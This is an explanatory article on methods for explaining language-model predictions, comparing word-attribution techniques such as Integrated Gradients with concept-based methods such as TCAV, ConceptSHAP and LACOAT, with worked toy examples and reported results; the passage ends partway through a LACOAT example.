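# Explaining language model predictions by concepts in hidden representations instead of input words

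## From scoring words to scoring concepts

A language model is a neural network that computes a prediction from text, such as the label "positive" for a film review or the next word of a sentence. The computation uses millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly from them. Early work on explaining these outputs concentrated on scoring how much each input word contributed, then showing the scores by shading some words darker than others. Another line of work explains the prediction by patterns inside the network, such as a cluster of similar uses of a word, or a direction in the network's vector space that stands for praise of the acting. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) offer both kinds of explanation in one software library and call them complementary.

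### How a model gets from text to a prediction

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from other tokens into every token's vector, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" stands nearby. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden representation at that layer.

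A BERT-style classifier puts one extra token, [CLS], in front of the text. It has no meaning of its own. Through self-attention its vector picks up information from the whole text, and the output layer computes the label from the last-layer [CLS] representation alone:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\text{[CLS]}} + b)$$

Here $h_{\text{[CLS]}}$ is the vector, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights that turn it into one raw score (a logit) per label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Anything in a 300-word review that affects the label must be encoded in that single vector.

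Generative models work in much the same way. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, separates encoder-only models such as BERT, in which each token draws on context from both sides, from decoder-only models such as GPT-4, in which a token draws only on what precedes it. A decoder-only model multiplies the last-layer representation at the final position by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a logit for each token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To explain a generated word, one can treat its logit like the logit of a label.

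### What a word score contains

Token attribution scores each input word or subword by its contribution to the prediction. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, is an obvious score, but it can fail. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1 and not 0.

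Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output for the label in question, $x_i$ is one number in the input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line; Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough in most cases. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so one then combines their scores into a single score per word, often by adding them. The method needs no change to the network, and its scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property called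 completeness.

A toy model shows what this accounting leaves out. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ do the same for "good", and let the sentiment score be $F = x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, a crude model of negation. In a second model, $G = -x_1$, "not" always lowers the score and "good" has no effect.

| Words in the review | Negation model $F$ | Bad-word model $G$ |
|---|---|---|
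| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |

For the review "not good", the line from baseline to input runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. In the negation model, the gradient for "not" is $-2\alpha$, which averages to −1. The gradient for "good" is $1 - 2\alpha$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages to 0. So "not" gets −1, "good" gets 0, and the sum is −1, as completeness requires. The bad-word model yields the same two scores, so a reader can't tell the models apart by their scores. A reader who sees "good" at zero would probably conclude that the model ignored the word, which is true of the bad-word model but not of the negation model.

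SHAP, another common method, has the same problem. It averages a word's effect over the combinations of other words it could join, and on this example it also gives −1 and 0. The axioms behind Integrated Gradients don't settle what a correct score would be either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects several sets of axioms that each single out the straight-line method, and points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves wrote that they had not addressed interactions between input features.

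*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) measures interactions between words. It applies Integrated Gradients to its own output to find how much one word changes the score of another. In the toy example, the effect of "not" on the score of "good" is −½ in the negation model and 0 in the bad-word model, so this measure distinguishes the two models. The paper also compares two real models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, and the pair "not bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

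So scoring pairs of words solves much of the "not good" problem without using concepts. But it requires a score for every pair, or 40,000 scores for a 200-word review, and patterns that need three or more words remain hard to see.

### The case for concepts, and for words

Another criticism of word scores is that they don't distinguish between different uses of the same word. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. By the middle layers, a model may well have different hidden representations for these uses, but a high score on "trump" looks the same for all of them. If a classifier has mistaken the verb for the politician, someone debugging it would want to know that, and the word score doesn't show it. Pairwise scores help only if the reader can guess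 from the paired words which meaning the model used.

Scoring the tokens at a later layer does not solve this problem. When Yu and colleagues did so for a sentiment classifier, the most important token in the last layer was [CLS], as expected from how the output layer works. This does not explain the prediction, because every review has the same [CLS] token and the information is in its vector. Their method, LACOAT, links a prediction to clusters of similar word uses from the training data. They hypothesize that the cluster matching a word's representation is the facet of the word that the model used. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs testing, because a vector can carry information that later layers never use.

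Word scores have some advantages over concepts. They refer to text the reader can see, and they don't require a second model, a collection of hidden representations or a decision about how many concepts to look for. Concept methods may also depend on word scores. LACOAT, in its original setup, uses Integrated Gradients to choose which tokens to explain.

Token attribution is also still improving. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the final hidden representation $y$ of a generative model and ask how far a small nudge to the embedding $x_t$ of an input token can move $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

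$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

The direction $v$ determines what the scores explain. Semantic Scope sets $v$ to a target word's row of the vocabulary matrix, so the scores explain that word's logit. Temperature Scope points $v$ along $y$ itself, so they explain the model's confidence. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a change to $y$ would most alter the whole distribution over next words. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all tokens.

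Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They tested six models of one to four billion parameters on 1,000 narrative passages and 1,000 German-to-English translation passages. On narrative passages with the smallest LLaMA model, zeroing random tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.26 on average, compared with 1.19 for tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients and 1.32 for those chosen by Fisher Scope. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients beat the best Scope on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

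The margins in the ten wins are small, between 0.03 and 0.16. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the better of two established methods on the same passages they used for the comparison, which slightly favours the Scopes because there were more of them to choose from. They also computed Integrated Gradients with only 20 points, which may explain some of its deficit. Sundararajan and colleagues had used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. Liu and colleagues suggest, with an example, that the all-zero baseline is another reason, because inputs near it resemble no real text and the gradients there concentrate on the first few tokens whatever the text is about. The ranking of methods does depend partly on the baseline. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in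 all twelve combinations, including the one that the Scopes had lost before.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its average probability when one prompt token is replaced by each token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each replacement. The logarithm of the ratio is the token's score. Both proposals improve how tokens are scored, but neither distinguishes between different uses of the same word, such as "trump".

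### What a concept explanation consists of

When a method scores words, the text supplies the units, and each word serves as its own label. A concept method has to find and name its units as well as score them, which takes three steps. Concept extraction finds patterns in the hidden representations. Concept importance scores each pattern's contribution to the prediction. Concept naming describes the pattern in readable form, such as a label, a list of words or a few example sentences. Each step can fail on its own. For example, a real pattern may play no part in the prediction, or an important one may get a misleading name. Poché and colleagues organize their library around similar steps, with a separate first stage for collecting the hidden representations.

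Extraction produces latent concepts, which come in three main forms. The simplest is a cluster, made by collecting the hidden representations of many words or sentences and grouping those that lie close together. Each representation belongs to one group, and a group might contain, for example, the uses of "trump" as a verb.

When a concept is a direction, a representation can contain it to different degrees. If $v$ is a unit vector that stands for praise of the acting, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how much of that concept a representation $h$ contains, and one review can have a lot of it along with some of several other concepts. Standard methods for decomposing data can produce such directions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a comparison of extraction methods that included principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix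 factorisation, with single neurons as the baseline.

A learned feature comes from an additional network. The usual one is a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to rewrite a hidden representation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Each entry $d_k$ is also a direction, but training sets all the entries at once, and the network computes which few are active for a given text and how strongly.

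The word "concept" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) defines whole sentences as concepts. The paper deals with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible, so it trains a surrogate model on prompts and responses to judge how well sentences of one fit sentences of the other. A second network then picks out the prompt sentences that mattered most for a given part of the response. The paper notes the contrast with latent vectors. Its concepts are pieces of the input, with vectors from a separate sentence encoder, while latent concepts come from inside the model being explained. The method is in effect attribution with a larger unit than the token.

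Explanations of either kind can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. Integrated Gradients and LACOAT are both local. A global explanation can't simply replace a local one, or the reverse. For example, praise of the acting may raise the score of most positive reviews in a dataset but play no part in the review being explained.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

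Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that authors had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the computer made the prediction.

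They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, but every highlight would still misrepresent what the model did. This matters a good deal for concepts, because a fluent name can make an explanation very plausible even if it is unfaithful.

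The main alternative is ablation, which means removing what was scored as important and running the model again to see whether the prediction changes. Two versions are common for words: removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes, or keeping only those words and measuring how much of the output remains. In the toy negation model, removing "not" from "not good" changes the output from −1 to 1, and removing "good" changes it from −1 to 0. Ablation therefore counts "good" as important, and even as a negative word, while Integrated Gradients gave it a score of zero. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, who do not necessarily endorse the assumption, methods that explain a prediction by shading words assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The assumption fails for the negation model because the effect of "good" depends on whether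 "not" is there.

Ablation of a concept takes place in the hidden representation. For a direction $v$ of length one, the edit is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

after which the remaining layers run as usual. If the label's probability drops, that is evidence that the model used the concept. If it stays put, either the concept played no part or the same information is available elsewhere in the vector. Even a drop is open to doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, in the case of images, that a score may fall simply because the altered input looks like nothing the network met in training. The worry carries over to a review with words zeroed out, and to an edited vector that no real text would have produced.

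Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They do not expect any explanation to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs.

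## Concept activation vectors: testing a concept chosen in advance

The most direct way to get a concept is to have a person choose and name it, then supply examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built on this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They developed it for image classifiers, where the standard example is testing whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". It needs only hidden representations and gradients, so it also works on text.

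### From examples to a score

Suppose someone wants to know whether praise of the acting pushes a review classifier towards "positive". They collect reviews that praise the acting and a random set of reviews, run both sets through the model, and record the hidden representations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart using a flat boundary (a line, in two dimensions). The concept activation vector $v$, or concept vector for short, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the side with the concept examples.

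This vector locates the concept in the layer but doesn't show whether the later layers respond to it. To find out, TCAV measures how fast the label's logit changes when an input's hidden representation moves a tiny distance along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden representation of input $x$, and $g$ stands for the remaining layers, which turn it into the logit. The result $S(x)$ is a directional derivative, one number per input. The TCAV score is the share of inputs with the label for which this number is positive:

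$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost all of these inputs towards the label, and a score near 0 means it pushes almost all of them away from it. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Even two random sets of examples will yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of vectors learned from random examples alone.

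The whole calculation fits in two dimensions. Let the concept examples have hidden representations (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the random examples (0, 0) and (1, −1). The line $h_1 + h_2 = 2$ separates them with the widest margin, so the concept vector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, or about (0.71, 0.71). Let the logit for "positive" be $g = 3h_1 - h_2^2$, which has the gradient $(3, -2h_2)$. Four positive reviews then give these results:

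| Hidden representation | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 2.12 |
| (1, 1) | (3, −2) | 0.71 |
| (3, −1) | (3, 2) | 3.54 |
| (2, 2) | (3, −4) | −0.71 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Suppose a different random sample had turned the vector by 15 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87). The derivative for the second review would drop to −0.23 and the score to 0.5, so the concept would no longer seem to matter. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this instability mathematically and on four types of data, one of them text. They found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The TCAV score may remain unstable even with many examples, because if an input's derivative is zero for the ideal vector, the slightest error in the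 estimated vector determines whether the derivative comes out positive or negative. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to $1/s$. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth score, which should also help because an input with a derivative near zero then has no sharp threshold to cross.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of wrong captions. To see which networks relied on the captions, they tested each one on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. For cucumbers, for example, both the TCAV score for the picture concept and the accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions.

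Fifty crowd workers also looked at maps that shaded the important pixels, some of them made with Integrated Gradients. The workers identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison with TCAV is uneven, though, because nobody tested whether the workers could read TCAV scores any better.

### What the scores revealed about an abuse classifier

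Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) applied TCAV to text in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They wanted to know how pre-pandemic classifiers would handle the anti-Asian abuse that came with COVID-19. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, from implicit abuse, such as a tweet insisting the illness is really the "wuhanvirus".

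They trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on two general collections of abusive language, Wikipedia comments and the Founta collection of tweets. They then tested the classifiers on two collections of pandemic tweets. In COVID-HATE, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in the part of East Asian Prejudice that they checked. The Wikipedia classifier ranked a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one 74% of the time on COVID-HATE and 64% of the time on East Asian Prejudice, where 50% is chance.

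To explain the difference, Nejadgholi and colleagues defined six concepts with 100 tweets each. They first tried the usual linear classifier, but its results depended so heavily on the choice of random tweets that they couldn't be reproduced. Instead, they averaged the [CLS] representations of five concept examples to get a vector, repeating this 1,000 times per concept. They counted how often each vector raised the logit for "abusive" across 2,000 random tweets. The table gives the mean scores for the two general classifiers and for one trained on East Asian Prejudice.

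| Concept | Wikipedia | Founta | East Asian Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, not hateful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Implicit abuse from East Asian Prejudice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Implicit abuse from COVID-HATE | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| General hate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The general classifiers responded strongly to explicit abuse of a kind absent from their training data, and weakly or not at all to implicit abuse. This fits their poor results on East Asian Prejudice. The last column also shows a drawback of narrow training, because the classifier that recognised implicit anti-Asian abuse didn't respond to hate against other groups.

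A score of zero is the baseline here, not a sign of a strong negative effect. Random tweets score 0.00, though they should score about 0.5 under the original method. This is probably because an average of concept examples, with nothing subtracted, also contains whatever ordinary tweets have in common, and moving towards an ordinary tweet makes almost any input look less abusive. Nejadgholi and colleagues add that a concept can score zero because it was missing from the training data, because it doesn't matter to the label, or because its examples have too little in common.

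Running the classifier on the 100 implicit tweets and counting its misses would probably have shown much the same weakness. The method is more useful in their extension to single tweets. They averaged a new tweet with two explicit examples and recomputed the score, which stays near 1 if the tweet is explicit and drops if it isn't. They used the score to choose extra training data for the Wikipedia classifier. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores raised the 64% on East Asian Prejudice to 81%. Adding the 4,000 tweets on which the classifier was least confident gave 69%, and adding the full training set of 16,000 gave 72%. They picked the best number of tweets using the same test data, which gives both selection methods an advantage over the full set. But both had that advantage, and the gap between 81% and 69% is large.

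### Present in the layer but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed with BERT that a linear classifier can read information from a layer even when the model doesn't use it there. They erased grammatical information from the last layer and checked whether BERT could still predict words. To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages, and BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

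| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |

A classifier could identify phrase boundaries from the layer with good accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties studied, classifier accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and then only carry the information forward.

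The word predictions were so accurate because BERT's input included the word being predicted. With that word masked, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was erased. Erasing phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly in its normal training task.

However, their erasure technique removes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses them. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per category, the one from that category's average to the average of the rest. Removing grammatical relations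 such as "subject of" this way lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. The original study had reported a fall to 7%. With LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could read, accuracy was 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original study implied.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries. Removing too much would exaggerate the damage, so it can't explain why there was none, which makes the omission less serious.

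TCAV's derivative is meant to distinguish information a model uses from information it encodes but doesn't use. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies it this way to systems that grade people speaking a second language, which may encode a speaker's gender or first language without it affecting the grade.

The standard TCAV score is a poor guide to this, because it counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. For example, if a model has the logit $g = 3h_1 + 0.001h_2$ and the concept vector is (0, 1), the derivative is 0.001 for every input. This is tiny but always positive, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. One remedy is to report the size as well, as the speaking-assessment study does, with a scaling that makes sizes comparable across layers. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*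 (2023), which applies TCAV to RoBERTa abuse classifiers, adds a second score based on the size of the positive derivatives. Erasing the concept with one of the more precise techniques and running the model again can give stronger evidence.

### Different layers and mixed concepts

A TCAV score is computed at one layer and may differ at another. Nicolson and colleagues call vectors in two layers consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect on the later layer as adding the second there directly. They proved that this can hold for all inputs only if the layers in between compute a linear function plus a part that is unchanged by adding the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. When they searched for the most consistent vector in an image classifier, the two effects still differed.

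Scores from different layers can even contradict each other. In a network trained on pictures of simple shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes at every layer with over 93% accuracy. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class for the shapes and 2.1% for ordinary photographs. But at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority in 23% of combinations for the shapes and 14% for the photographs.

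Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers. *GCAV* (2025) fuses the vectors from all layers into one. This produces a single answer, but Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different parts of the same concept, and fusing the vectors may hide those differences.

Another problem is that a concept vector can contain more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of the shapes dataset in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. They consider the score misleading, because the network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. But the network could still have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake, because every red shape in this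 dataset is a triangle.

Concepts in text overlap at least as much. Reviews that praise the acting tend to praise the rest of the film too, so a vector that separates them from random reviews will probably also capture a good deal of general enthusiasm. Its TCAV score for "positive" would be high even if the model had learned nothing about acting. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes how a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts, and proposes auditing several concepts together.

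One check is to compute the cosine similarity between concept vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing these similarities with the relations one would expect between the concepts. One can also replace the random examples with examples of a related concept, as Kim and colleagues proposed in the original paper. A vector that separates praise of the acting from praise of the directing should contain much less of the enthusiasm they share, but it can only show how the two compare.

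### Concepts that nobody thought to test

None of these remedies helps with a concept that the user never considered. Someone may test ten concepts, get ten high scores and still miss what drives most of the predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to measure how much a set of concepts leaves out. For each part of a text, they take the dot product of its hidden representation with every concept vector and set small values to zero. A small extra network turns these few numbers back into a hidden representation, from which the model's own later layers compute the label. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the intact model:

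$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to recover the model's full accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues find concepts without a user's suggestions by optimising the vectors for high completeness. An added term in the objective favours vectors close to groups of real text segments and far from one another.

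Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness of a set among its members using Shapley values, the averaging rule that SHAP applies to words. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the share of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\bigr]$$

Concept $i$'s share is the average rise in completeness when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, B alone has 0.5, and both together have 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4. The shares add up to the combined completeness of 0.9.

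The approach also handles combinations that TCAV misses. For example, a model might assign a label when exactly one of two concepts is present, with the logit $a + b - 2ab$. The derivative along $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is 1 when $b$ is absent and −1 when it is present. Among inputs with the label, $b$ is present in half, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the value for no consistent effect. Completeness is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together, so ConceptSHAP gives each half the credit.

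Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, using ten-word segments. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. They also appended five segments typical of a concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction, which had been 0.516 before the addition on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

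| Frequent words in typical segments | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with added segments |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| like, love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four moved the prediction in the expected direction, but adding words like "worst" and "awful" to a review would do that under almost any explanation. It is more interesting that the concept with the highest ConceptSHAP score had a much smaller effect than the one with words like "worst". Yeh and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the blunter one misses, which would raise accuracy without changing the average prediction much. The four ConceptSHAP scores add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to 0.97.

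Concepts can have a high completeness score without being informative. The four concepts here are roughly two kinds of negative wording and two kinds of positive wording, and the model's only task is to classify reviews as negative or positive. A single vector for "positive review" could come close to the same completeness, but the reader would learn little more from it than from the label.

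## LACOAT: linking a prediction to clusters of word uses

The concepts that Yeh and colleagues discover apply to the whole model, whereas LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), the clustering method of Yu and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. Its idea of clustering word uses came from an earlier study of BERT by some of the same researchers.

### Clusters of word uses in BERT

Much earlier work on what language models encode tested for categories chosen in advance, such as parts of speech. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for groupings without choosing them first. They took 250,000 sentences of news text, about five million tokens, and discarded function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. This left about 210,000 word uses. They recorded the hidden representation of each use at every layer, averaging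 the vectors when BERT split a word into pieces. They then grouped the representations at each layer into 1,000 clusters.

Three annotators examined 279 random clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful, which meant they could name something the words had in common. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used 174 different labels, 152 of which described meaning, such as places in Germany or land animals.

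Many clusters were finer than the usual linguistic categories. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages and another contained decimal numbers used for sums of money, though a standard part-of-speech tagger gives all of them the same tag. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a single part-of-speech tag, even though Dalvi and colleagues required only 90% of a cluster's words to have that tag. Near the input, many clusters grouped words that shared a string of letters, while grammatical categories were more common in the middle and upper layers.

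It can be hard to tell what a cluster represents. One cluster contained the words "mothers", "aunts" and "grannies" along with "housekeepers", "maids" and "nannies". Dalvi and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT associates these jobs with women, but the cluster could also be about the household. Even a correct label describes only what the words have in common. LACOAT also connects clusters to predictions, which the earlier study did not do.

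### The four modules

LACOAT's first module extracts concepts by running the training data for a task through the classifier and clustering the hidden representations at each layer, as *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) also did. Yu and colleagues drop words that occur fewer than five times and keep up to 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. They keep the [CLS] token of every text. For Llama 2, a generative model, they cluster only the representation of each prompt's last token, which serves the same purpose as [CLS].

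The limit of 20 is based on the assumption that no word has more than 20 different uses. But a random sample of 20 occurrences may not include every use. If a use accounts for 5% of a common word's occurrences, the sample will miss it about 36% of the time.

The clustering algorithm is called agglomerative hierarchical clustering. It starts with every representation in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's criterion determines which two. It selects the pair whose merger adds the least to the total squared distance between the representations and the average of their cluster. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the added amount is

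$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

The merging stops at a preset number of clusters. Yu and colleagues use 400 for sentiment and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), and 600 for part-of-speech tagging and for detecting toxic comments. A cluster can contain words, [CLS] tokens or both.

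The second module selects which parts of a new text to explain. It computes Integrated Gradients for the representations at the chosen layer, ranks the tokens by score, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their scores add up to half of the total.

The third module assigns the representation of each remaining token to a cluster. It is a logistic regression, trained on the clustered representations with their cluster numbers as labels. For a representation $z$, the probability of cluster $k$ is

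$$P(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot z + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot z + b_j}}$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. It would be simpler to pick the cluster with the nearest average, but Dalvi and colleagues had found this inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes. LACOAT has no separate score for concept importance. A cluster counts as important because an important token belongs to it.

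The fourth module names the concept. It gives ChatGPT the new text and the words or sentences in the cluster, and prompts it for a short summary of the most prominent relation between them. The prompt leaves out both the predicted label and the true one. When Yu and colleagues included the predicted label, ChatGPT explained how the label fitted the text and the cluster, even if the label was wrong.

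Leaving out the label avoids this problem, but ChatGPT also has no information about how the classifier computed its prediction. It can only describe what the texts have in common, which may not be what the classifier responded to. For example, if a cluster contains scathing reviews of horror films, the summary might mention horror even though only the scathing tone affected the label.

### A worked example

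A toy example with invented numbers shows how the first three modules work together. Suppose that a sentiment classifier's hidden representations at a middle layer have only two dimensions, and that the training data contain five word uses:

| Word | Context | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| cold | "the jokes left me cold" | (4, 1) |
| dull | "a dull plot" | (5, 1) |
| flat | "the dialogue falls flat" | (5, 3) |
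| cold | "a cold winter night" | (1, 5) |
| icy | "an icy road" | (1, 7) |

The first merger joins "dull" and the "cold" of the jokes, because this adds the least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster averages. The squared distance between the two is 1, so the merger adds ½ × 1 = 0.5. Next, the wintry "cold" joins "icy", which adds ½ × 4 = 2. Then "flat" joins the first pair, whose average is (4.5, 1), and this adds ⅔ × 4.25 ≈ 2.83. If the merging stops at two clusters, one contains words for disappointment, including one use of "cold", and the other contains words for low temperature, including the other use.

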